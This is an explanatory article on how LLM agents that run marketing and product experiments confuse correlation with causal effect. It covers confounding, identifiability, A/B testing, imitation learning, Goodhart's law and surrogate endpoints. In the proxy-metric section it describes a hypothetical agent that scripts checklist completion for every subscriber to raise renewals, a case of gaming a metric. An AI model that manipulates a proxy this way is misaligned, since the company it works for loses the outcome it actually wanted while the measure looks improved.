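# Causal misidentification by language model agents that run business experiments

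## How a correlation differs from the effect of an action

Companies have begun to give parts of their marketing and product work to LLM agents, which are large language models that use tools over many steps, for example to run code, set prices or launch tests. Much of this work involves choosing interventions, which are actions that set a variable to a value, such as setting a price or deciding who gets a coupon. To choose well, an agent has to predict what an intervention will change, often using only records from when no test was running. Causal misidentification is the mistake of assuming that changing a variable would change an outcome when the two are only correlated.

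An agent working for a shop that sends out coupons reads last month's sales and finds that customers who got a coupon bought more often than customers who did not. The agent then has to decide whether the shop should send more coupons.

Suppose 4,000 of the shop's 10,000 customers are loyal and the other 6,000 shop there occasionally. In a given month, 30% of the loyal customers and 10% of the occasional ones buy something, whether or not they have a coupon. To reward loyalty, the marketing department sent coupons to 3,000 loyal customers but only 1,000 occasional ones.

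| Customers | Got a coupon | Of these, bought | No coupon | Of these, bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 3,000 | 900 (30%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| Occasional | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 5,000 | 500 (10%) |
| All | 4,000 | 1,000 (25%) | 6,000 | 800 (13.3%) |

The agent's figures in the bottom row are correct, and with thousands of customers in each group, the gap between 25% and 13.3% is far too large to be due to chance. An agent that mistook this gap for the effect of the coupon would expect that sending coupons to the remaining 6,000 customers would raise the number of buyers among them from 800 to 1,500. The number would stay at 800, and the shop would have given all of those buyers a discount without gaining any sales.

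The upper rows show why. Within each group, customers with and without coupons buy at the same rate, but the coupon holders include many more loyal customers. If the shop had chosen the recipients at random, each half of 5,000 would have held about 2,000 loyal and 3,000 occasional customers, and about 900 people (18%) in each half would have bought.

### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl put this difference into notation. P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where X happens to take a certain value. P(Y | do(X)), as Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains it, is the probability of Y if someone enforced that value of X across the whole population. For the coupon the two come apart, although both are averages of the same two buying rates:

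P(buys | coupon) = 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.25

P(buys | do(coupon)) = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.18

The two lines differ only in their weights. The first uses the share of loyal customers among those who happened to get a coupon, which is three quarters, and the second uses their share among all customers, which is 40%. The second line follows a general method that analysts call adjustment or standardisation, which takes the outcome rate within each group and weights it by the group's share of the whole population. This method gives the effect of acting only if the comparison within each group is fair.

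The average treatment effect is the mean outcome if everybody got the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did, or E(Y | do(X = 1)) − E(Y | do(X = 0)). For free delivery, it is the average spend per customer if everyone got free delivery minus the average if no one did. For the coupon, it is 0.18 − 0.18 = 0. A zero average can still hide effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, describes an invented population of 20 in which a heart transplant saves six people and kills six others, so the death rate is the same with or without transplants. A coupon could likewise win over some customers and put off just as many. These individual effects cannot be observed, because each customer either gets the coupon or does not, and the outcome under the other choice never occurs.

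To say exactly what do(X) means, Pearl uses a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable is produced from its causes. The shop needs three:

loyal = f₁(u₁)

coupon = f₂(loyal, u₂)

buys = f₃(loyal, u₃)

The u terms stand for everything else that affects the variables, such as a customer's mood or a misprinted address. To predict the effect of an intervention, one replaces the equation for the chosen variable with a fixed value ("coupon = 1 for everybody") and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes the second equation, and with it the marketing department's habit of favouring loyal customers. Purchases do not change, because the coupon does not appear on the right-hand side of the third equation. The method assumes that the equations are independent, meaning that changing how coupons go out does not change how people decide to buy.

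### When records are enough to work out an effect

Suppose the shop never recorded which customers were loyal, so the agent has only the bottom row of the table. The mix of loyal and occasional customers would produce that row. The same row would also appear if all customers were alike, a clerk gave coupons to a random 40% of them, and each coupon raised the chance of buying from 13.3% to 25%. The average treatment effect is zero in the first case and 11.7 percentage points in the second. The agent could not tell which case it was in even with ten million customers instead of ten thousand, because both cases would still give the same two percentages.

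Pearl's definition of an identifiable effect turns on this kind of comparison. An effect Q is identifiable, given a set of assumptions, if any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of data P also agree on the effect:

P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

The two shops violate the condition, so the right answer to "what does the coupon do?" from the bottom row alone is abstention, which means declining to give an effect because the data and assumptions do not support one. If the shop records loyalty, and nothing else influences both who gets a coupon and who buys, the effect is identifiable and adjusting for loyalty gives the correct effect, which is zero.

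Much depends on that second "if", and it comes from outside the data. Pearl writes that "one cannot substantiate causal claims from associations alone, even at the population level". Records offer a partial check. The assumptions of a causal model, taken together, often imply that two variables should be unrelated within certain groups, and an agent can test whether they are. A failed test rules out the model, but passing proves little because other models may imply the same pattern. No single causal assumption can be tested this way on its own. An agent with a sales database may therefore need information that is in someone's memory rather than in the records, such as how the marketing department picks recipients, and it has to think to ask for it.

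### How correlations arise without the effect

Loyalty in the coupon example is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Confounding can also hide a real benefit or make it look like harm. The *Causal Inference* textbook gives a hypothetical example in which aspirin halves five-year mortality, but doctors prescribe it mostly to patients at high risk. In the records, aspirin users die one and a half times as often as non-users, so a physician who acts on the records withholds a drug that works. Similarly, a business might offer a win-back discount to subscribers who are about to cancel. Discounts and cancellations will then correlate in the data, and an agent could scrap an offer that was keeping subscribers. In simple cases the direction of the error is predictable. If the confounder moves treatment and a good outcome in the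 same direction, as loyalty does, the raw comparison makes the treatment look better than it is. If it moves them in opposite directions, the treatment looks worse than it is. This rule can fail when there are several confounders.

Correlations alone do not determine which columns an agent should adjust for, because that depends on which variable causes which. Pearl points out that a long-standard definition of a confounder, any variable that correlates with both the treatment and the outcome, also includes variables that should not be adjusted for. Suppose coupons increase purchases by bringing people to the website. Site visits then correlate with both coupons and purchases, and an agent that compares only customers with equal numbers of visits will remove the effect it was trying to measure.

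In reverse causation, the supposed effect is really the cause. If a firm sets each quarter's advertising budget at 5% of the previous quarter's sales, and sales tend to rise or fall for several quarters at a time, advertising and sales will rise and fall together even if no customer notices the advertisements. Ordinary algebra doesn't show which one is the cause, because "budget = 0.05 × sales" and "sales = 20 × budget" are the same equation. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright showed the direction of causation by drawing arrows from causes to effects beside his equations, and structural causal models also represent that direction.

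Selection bias is a distortion that arises when the variables under study affect which cases enter the data. Suppose a shop shows a new sign-up form to 1,000 of its 2,000 visitors and the old form to the rest, and 100 people in each group go on to buy. The new form is more tedious, so only 400 visitors register with it, compared with 500 with the old one. The 100 visitors it deters would not have bought anyway. An analyst who looks only at registered users finds that 20% buy with the old form and 25% with the new, so the new form seems to increase sales even though it does not. This false effect comes entirely from excluding visitors who did not register, and involves neither loyalty nor any other common cause.

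### Randomisation and the A/B test

Randomisation means that chance alone decides who gets the treatment. In the equations above, the shop replaces its rule for handing out coupons with a coin toss. Loyalty cannot influence a coin toss, so the two groups will have roughly the same share of loyal customers. They will also have roughly the same share of every unrecorded trait, which adjustment cannot provide. *Causal Inference* calls such groups exchangeable, meaning that the expected result would be the same if the staff had treated the other group instead.

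An A/B test applies this to a website or an app by randomly assigning users to two versions and comparing their outcomes. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes the simplest design, in which half of the users get the existing system and half get the same system with one new feature, while software records what they do. According to the chapter, the measure should be available within the length of the test, and the company should believe that it causally drives its long-term aims. Randomly assigning the feature does not show whether that belief is true. This matters whenever a proxy metric, a quicker or cheaper measure, takes the place of the goal.

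A test of this kind has limits that can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion. In the coupon test with 5,000 customers per arm, chance would usually leave the two purchase rates within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, but seldom at exactly 18% each. Randomisation also doesn't protect against selection that happens after assignment, so the analysis of the sign-up form above would still have gone wrong if the form had been part of a randomised test. Restricting a test to logged-in users before the coin toss doesn't cause this problem, although the result then applies only to logged-in users. The simple comparison also assumes that one customer's treatment doesn't affect other customers. If people pass their coupon codes on to friends in the other arm, the two arms will differ less than a world with coupons would differ from a world without them.

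### Paid search at eBay, and 663 experiments at Facebook

eBay used to pay Google to show its advertisements beside search results, and it believed that these advertisements brought in sales it would not otherwise have made. The belief had the same flaw as the coupon table. People who search for something and click on an advertisement for it mostly meant to buy already. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, reported a series of field experiments at eBay that broke the connection. In one of them, which *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes, the company halted its Google search advertising in a sample of cities and kept it running in others. Returns came out at a fraction of the non-experimental estimates. For brand keywords, meaning searches that contain the company's own name, the advertisements had no measurable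 short-term benefit at all. When the paid link disappeared, people clicked on eBay's ordinary, unpaid link, which ranked high on the page.

Search advertising can work. When Coviello, Gneezy and Goette (2017) used the same design for the car site Edmunds.com, whose unpaid links ranked less well, half of the paid traffic disappeared once the brand advertisements stopped. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* suggests that the eBay result may therefore hold only for companies in a similar market position. An experiment measures an action's effect in the setting where it was run, and applying the result elsewhere requires a further assumption.

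Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better data and better statistics could replace an experiment like eBay's. They used 663 randomised advertising experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020, each of which gave them a trustworthy estimate of the advertisements' effect. They then set the control group aside and tried to estimate the same effect by comparing users who saw an advertisement with eligible users who happened not to see it. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted for more than 5,000 user-level features, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of who would buy. One of their methods, stratified propensity score matching, compares users who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, uses flexible models to predict both exposure and outcome, and corrects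 for the bias these models introduce. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisements raised the outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to the cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

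For purchases, even the better method gave a median lift almost five times the experimental median. In the published version of the study, where the medians differ slightly, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) report a typical error of 62 percentage points for purchases, compared with a median experimental lift of 6%.

These advertisers had all chosen to experiment, and on a large scale, so the size of the error may differ for others, but its cause probably applies to them too. Facebook picks who sees an advertisement through an auction that depends partly on how likely each user is to respond, and it does not normally store the details of each auction, so the confounder is missing from the data. Gordon and colleagues consider this more a problem of data than of models, and it is hard to see how a better analyst, human or machine, could solve it with the same data.

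### What the agents do, and where the errors come in

Companies give LLM agents tasks that range from reading records of experiments to acting on them. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that consists of a language model, a set of tools and background material on the company's experiments. Of the requests it gets, 45% are to fetch results and another 20% are for diagnostic checks, and people decide whether to launch. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that does more. It draws on reports of past experiments, proposes a change to the recommendation system, interprets the results of the live test and then sets up the next round.

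An agent that reads ordinary logs is exposed to confounding, reverse causation and selection bias, because logs are observational data, records of what happened when nobody assigned the treatment at random. Kuaishou's agent is less exposed because the reports it reads describe A/B tests. It must still assume that a change that worked in one setting will work in another, which did not hold between eBay and Edmunds.com. Jiang and colleagues have the agent store the conditions under which each past strategy applied.

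A misread correlation does the least damage when it leads only to a proposal and a proper test follows. A test of the coupon idea would show about 18% in both arms, and the shop would have lost some time and a place in the testing queue. A poor result from an agent does not by itself prove poor causal reasoning. It can also come from a failure of search, in which the agent understands that correlations mislead but never thinks of the change that would have helped.

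An agent that can choose who gets the new version in a test may give it to the users most likely to respond, which repeats the problem with the marketing department's coupon list. When interpreting the results, an agent can spoil a sound experiment by dropping cases after assignment, as with the registered users above, or by comparing customers who redeemed their coupon with customers who never had one. Customers choose whether to redeem, so that comparison again mixes the coupon's effect with that of loyalty. False positives, results that signal an effect where there is none, can also arise at this stage, as can p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant.

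An agent's actions become part of next month's records. If it sends coupons to the customers it expects to buy, coupon holders will buy more than others, and the database will contain a correlation created by the agent's own targeting. Facebook's targeting system created this kind of correlation in its advertising data, and adjusting for 5,000 features was not enough to remove it. A company can protect itself by leaving a random few percent of customers out of every campaign, though it will lose some sales whenever the campaign works.

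## What theory says an agent can learn about causes from records

Learning from records of someone else's decisions caused problems in robotics before companies had LLM agents. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the term causal misidentification for a fault in behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. In the paper's example, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other has the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives properly on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that can see it has learned to brake when the light is on.

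The extra information did harm because the brake indicator light predicts braking so well in the recordings. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light is already on. Once the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it never starts braking. More recordings of the human driver would not reveal the fault, because the light and the braking occur together in those too.

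De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment, set in a realistic video game. A network that saw the car's recent positions predicted the expert's actions better than a network that did not, but it drove worse. It averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the numbers varied widely. De Haan and colleagues then ran their own tests on two control tasks and three Atari games, adding the previous action to what the network saw. With this addition, the network either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as it did without it, or never performed as well.

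Their fix relies on intervention. Each input may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, so *n* inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network that could act on any of these sets while ignoring the other inputs. To find the right set, they either let the network act under different sets and compared the total reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the sets led to different actions. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. In the Atari games, trial runs also helped, but questions to the expert did not. All of these tasks were simplified, and the researchers had planted a misleading input in each. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, later needed neither the expert nor the rewards, but they still intervened by varying the state in which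 each run starts.

A company could run into the brake-light problem by training an agent on records of which customers its support staff phoned to prevent cancellations. If staff open a "retention" ticket whenever they decide to call, the agent can predict their calls almost perfectly from the tickets. After the agent takes over, nobody opens tickets, so it phones nobody. This mistake is about what causes the staff's actions, whereas the coupon mistake was about what causes sales. Both correlations depended on how other people made the decisions.

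### Same records, opposite effects

The coupon totals fitted both a useless coupon and a useful one. Records can even leave open whether an action helps or does harm. Suppose a company reminds half of its subscribers by email that their subscription is about to renew. Of those who get the reminder 60% renew, and of the others 40% do. Here are two models of how this could come about. In model A, the company picks recipients by coin toss, and

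P(renews) = 0.4 + 0.2 × reminder

In model B, half of the subscribers use the product often. The company reminds 80% of these frequent users and 20% of the rest, and

P(renews) = 0.3 + 0.5 × frequent − 0.1 × reminder

In model B, 80% of the people who got a reminder are frequent users, of whom 70% renew, and 20% are infrequent users, of whom 20% renew, so the overall renewal rate is 60%. The same calculation for people without a reminder gives 40%. If the records leave out how often people use the product, the two models produce identical data. But a reminder raises the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points in model A, and lowers it by 10 points in model B, perhaps because it prompts people to cancel.

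*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three layers of questions, about what one would see, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened had one acted differently. Its causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the next layer unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to acting has no exceptions, so whatever the true model is, another model gives the same records but different effects.

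Even an absence of correlation proves little. In one example, treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records, yet in one model that fits those records the treatment raises the chance of recovery from a half to three quarters. Records of good decisions can mislead as well. In another invented population, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients whom it helps, and 74% of those who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, whereas 40% would survive if nobody took it. An agent that copied the doctors would do well, but it would cause deaths if it gave the drug to everyone.

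The theorem applies to records alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that added assumptions can still make an effect identifiable, as they did for the coupon. The same limit applies when a business makes decisions in sequence, such as setting a new price each week. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs pairs of models for that setting with matching records but different effects.

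### When a model takes its own action for evidence

An agent can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model that learns from recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, when the true chance is a half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

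The same thing can happen with discounts. Suppose demand for a product is either weak or strong for a whole quarter, with equal probability. The managers who used to set prices knew which, because they talked to retailers, and they offered a discount in 90% of weeks when demand was weak and 10% of weeks when it was strong. An agent learns from their price and sales history, which does not mention the retailers. In its first week it happens to offer a discount, and sales are good. With a discount, good sales have a probability of 0.8 if demand is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so they should halve the odds that demand is weak. But if the agent treats its own discount as though a manager had chosen it, the discount multiplies those odds by nine:

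odds(weak | discount, good sales) = 1 × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.8) = 4.5

odds(weak | do(discount), good sales) = 1 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 0.5

The upper line gives an 82% probability of weak demand, and the lower, correct line gives 33%. After a second week with a discount and good sales, the probabilities are 95% and 20%. The agent becomes more certain of weak demand as the evidence against it grows, and it keeps giving discounts because managers gave them when demand was weak.

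Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. In two of the three runs they show, a model that took its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. An agent should learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. In all three runs where the model did this, it ended up mostly playing the right machine. The rule is simple, but teaching it to a neural network is harder. In their method, the network acts first, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what they would have done. This method can't be used when only recordings of the expert exist, a case Ortega and colleagues considered an open problem.

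The delusion disappears if the agent can see what the expert saw. If the database included the retailers' reports, a discount would carry no extra information about demand, whoever chose it. A company can therefore reduce the risk by recording why people made decisions. Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models. A model's own earlier words are actions and the user's words are observations, but a model trained only to continue text handles both the same way.

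### What text adds to records

A language model learns from far more than sales tables, including text that makes many claims about causes. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, describe this as a loophole in the hierarchy theorem. Temperatures measured at different altitudes show only a correlation, but a reader can learn from an encyclopedia that greater altitude makes the air colder. The data then include the causal assumption that the theorem requires. Zečević and colleagues use the term meta SCM (structural causal model) for a model of where such statements come from. The observational data of a meta SCM contain answers to interventional questions about another SCM.

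One conjecture is that an LLM gets a causal question right only if the fact was in its training data and repeating it scores best on the training objective. If so, LLMs would "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", along with any falsehoods in the same data.

Repeating causal facts from training text is sometimes good enough for a business. For example, an agent might recall that people who search for a brand often meant to buy from it anyway, which is the kind of outside knowledge eBay needed to judge its search ads. But no published text contains the effect of one company's reminder emails on its own subscribers, so a "causal parrot", a model that only repeats causal claims it has read, could only say what is generally true of reminders.

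The conjecture is hard to test. Zečević and colleagues accept that it is probably infeasible to identify the relevant meta SCM or to show that recitation minimises the training error, so they tested only how well models answer questions. On 20 questions about chains of causes ("If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?"), GPT-3 got 45% right without worked examples. GPT-4 got all of them right, but it may have seen the questions in training. Quiz scores cannot show whether the conjecture is true, because a supporter can attribute any failure to a missing fact and any success to a memorised one. The models tested are also now several generations old.

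Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, took a more direct approach by keeping the answer out of the training data. They distinguish passive learning from learning from observational data, because a passive learner can still read the results of other people's experiments. The internet has many scientific papers and accounts of people debugging software, and a model could learn from these how to experiment, then discover new causal facts for itself.

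Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E, that influenced each other differently in each system. The expert first intervened on every variable in turn, then used what it had found to maximise one of them. In the training data D never influenced E, even indirectly, so the network could not have memorised that D affects E. They then gave the network systems in which E depended most strongly on paths through D, and let it run its own experiments. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched rules based on correlations. In a follow-up, they found that observing the new system was not enough and the network had to intervene in it, as one would expect from the hierarchy theorem.

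Ortega's self-delusion does not arise in this task, probably because the expert had no private information. This expert learned how each system worked from experiments that the network could see, whereas the expert in the two-box example already knew where the prize was. Business records are probably more often like the two-box example, since managers rarely write down everything they know.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In a game described in text, one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model could change objects to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the features mattered. Chinchilla could then handle games in which the third mattered, but only when the examples came with explanations or reasoning. Even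 if it was reciting a strategy, as a defender of the parrot view could argue, the strategy uncovered a fact that was not in the examples, which is what a company wants from an agent that runs A/B tests. The result may not carry over to a real business, because the study used small systems without feedback loops and with few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that confounding is no longer a problem. They expect models that also train on the results of their own actions, as many deployed LLMs do, to acquire more reliable causal strategies.

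### What a robust agent must have learned

One can also infer what an agent must know from its behaviour. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) does this for agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. A small example shows the idea behind the proof. A shop orders either a large or a small batch of ice cream each week, and the large batch is the better choice if the chance of high demand is above 50%. Somebody tells the ordering agent that with probability *q* a festival will guarantee high demand, and that otherwise the week will be ordinary. If the agent makes good decisions and switches to the large batch at *q* = 0.375, then the chance *p* of high demand in an ordinary week must satisfy 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.2. Repeating the test with the weather forced to be hot gives the chance of high demand under do(hot).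 With enough such tests, one can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions.

The theorem has these assumptions:

- A causal model describes the environment, including all common causes, and the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision does not affect any variable that goes on to affect the payoff.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible under every local intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions. It may know what has changed, but it cannot retrain.

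For almost all decision tasks of this kind, a perfect agent's decisions determine the full causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of perfect, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

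The ice cream order meets the second assumption because ordering stock does not change how many people want ice cream. Setting a price or sending a coupon violates it because both work by changing what customers do. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such decisions. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses that case.

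Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changing environments with changing goals. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe and reach, and with fixed probabilities *P* of moving from one state to another after each action. It can pursue goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

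|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.2 and an agent with δ = 0.1, this gives a maximum error of 19 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and 6 points if it can handle 101. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can perform its task perfectly even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

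A world model in this sense predicts what follows an action, so it contains some causal knowledge, but it can lack the kind a business needs. Richens and colleagues point out that if two variables change within the same time step, an agent can reach every goal perfectly without its model showing which one affects the other. Weekly site visits and weekly sales could be such a pair. They also note that their proof shows only that the world model's information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

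Both theorems assume an agent that is already robust or general, and neither shows that any particular LLM is. Doing well in a few tests is a much weaker condition than doing well under every mixture of interventions, or on every goal of 100 steps. Richens and Everitt also conclude from the 2024 result that an agent cannot be robust if its training data do not determine the causal model, which is a problem for an agent that has only records to learn from. Suppose an agent only forecasts how many subscribers will renew, its forecasts have no effect on anything, and the company then decides to send every subscriber a reminder. The right forecast is 60% if model A is true and 45% if model B is, and the agent cannot tell from the old records which one to give.

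## Why pursuing a proxy fails when the proxy does not cause the goal

A goal metric is the outcome a business wants, such as long-term profit or retention. It often takes too long to measure to guide weekly decisions, so companies rely on proxy metrics that tend to correlate with it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. All 26 agreed that platforms prioritize long-term outcomes but cannot run ordinary experiments long enough to observe them. Typical tests last between three days and three months, so an agent that runs them will spend most of its time improving proxies.

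Suppose a software company sells yearly subscriptions and gives new subscribers an onboarding checklist, with steps such as "import your contacts". Of 1,000 subscribers, 400 are keen and 600 are lukewarm. Keen subscribers are more likely to finish the checklist and more likely to renew, but finishing it does not affect whether anyone renews.

| Subscribers | Finished | Of these, renewed | Did not finish | Of these, renewed |
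|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 360 | 216 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Lukewarm | 60 | 6 (10%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All | 420 | 222 (52.9%) | 580 | 78 (13.4%) |

An agent assigned to raise renewals sees only the bottom row. It writes a script that completes the checklist for all 1,000 subscribers and expects 52.9% of them, or 529, to renew, but 300 renew, the same number as before.

This is the coupon mistake again, but an A/B test might not catch it here. If the agent tested its script with checklist completion as the measure, completion would rise from 42% to 100%, and the result would be highly significant. The test would correctly show that the script raises completion, but it would not test the separate causal claim that completion raises renewals.

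### Four ways in which a measure stops tracking a goal

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this breakdown.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric equals the goal plus random error, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck. Suppose an agent tests many email subject lines, and their true effects and the measurement errors follow the same normal distribution centered on zero. A subject line with a measured gain of four points then has an expected true gain of only two. The agent should still choose the subject line with the highest score. This can change if very large errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a power-law distribution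 with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Subscribers who log in more often may be more likely to renew, but an account that logs in 200 times a day probably belongs to a broken script. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly legendary example of British authorities in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. Support staff who get a bonus for each completed checklist might click through the steps themselves.

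Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention changes how the metric and the goal are related. It takes three forms:

- **Metric manipulation** sets the metric directly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades, and the checklist script does the same thing.
- **Intermediary intervention** acts on a step between the goal and the metric. If satisfied customers write good reviews, and good reviews raise a shop's rating, paying for reviews will raise the rating without satisfying anyone.
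- **Shared cause intervention** acts on whatever drives both. If the company somehow made all 1,000 subscribers keen, renewals would double to 600. Finishing the checklist would then predict nothing, because 60% would renew whether or not they had finished.

The last case shows that causal Goodhart is not always harmful, although it does make the metric less useful for later decisions. It doesn't require a mistake either, since the teacher knows that changing grades doesn't teach students anything. One cause of causal Goodhart is causal misidentification, in which the agent wrongly believes that the metric causes the goal.

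The checklist figures are still good for prediction. If the company wanted to interview 100 people who would probably renew, it could pick 100 finishers at random, and about 53 of them would renew. The correlation fails only when the agent changes whether people finish the checklist without changing how keen they are.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because trials that wait for deaths or cancers take years. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for the term: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it is related to the true outcome. In practice, this essentially requires that once one knows the surrogate S, the treatment carries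 no further information about the outcome Y:

P(Y | S, treatment) = P(Y | S)

The checklist fails this criterion. Among subscribers with a completed checklist, 52.9% would renew without the script, but only 30% with it. However, the company would need the renewal figures to find this out, and it was using the proxy to avoid waiting for them.

Pursuing a proxy can fail even when the proxy causes the goal. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate that improves the outcome, and still make the outcome worse. They called this the surrogate paradox and found that it can occur under several standard definitions of a surrogate.

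For example, suppose that finishing the checklist does help people, and the agent adds a pop-up that urges them to finish. The pop-up persuades 300 people who would have skipped the checklist, and their chance of renewing rises from 10% to 12%. It also annoys 100 others into abandoning a checklist they would have finished, and their chance falls from 80% to 20%. Completions rise by 200, but the company gains 6 renewals and loses 60. Finishing helps every one of these people, and the pop-up affects renewals only through the checklist, but it still does harm because the people it puts off benefit much more from finishing than the people it persuades. Statisticians have since derived conditions that rule out this paradox, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several that can be checked against data.

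The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. The drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them. The trial enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour (*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*) and whose extra beats responded to the drugs. It randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

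The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart and done little harm themselves, or the drugs may have done some other damage that outweighed the benefit. The trial could still show that the drugs were dangerous because it had a control group and counted deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also argues that doctors later extended the finding to heart conditions that the trial had not covered.

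### How often proxies mislead online platforms

Microsoft's search engine Bing once had a bug that gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy online controlled experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) reports that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because users had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements. Both numbers were key measures of Bing's progress, so an agent judging by them would have kept the bug. In a separate experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing made its results worse on purpose, and users gradually came back less often.

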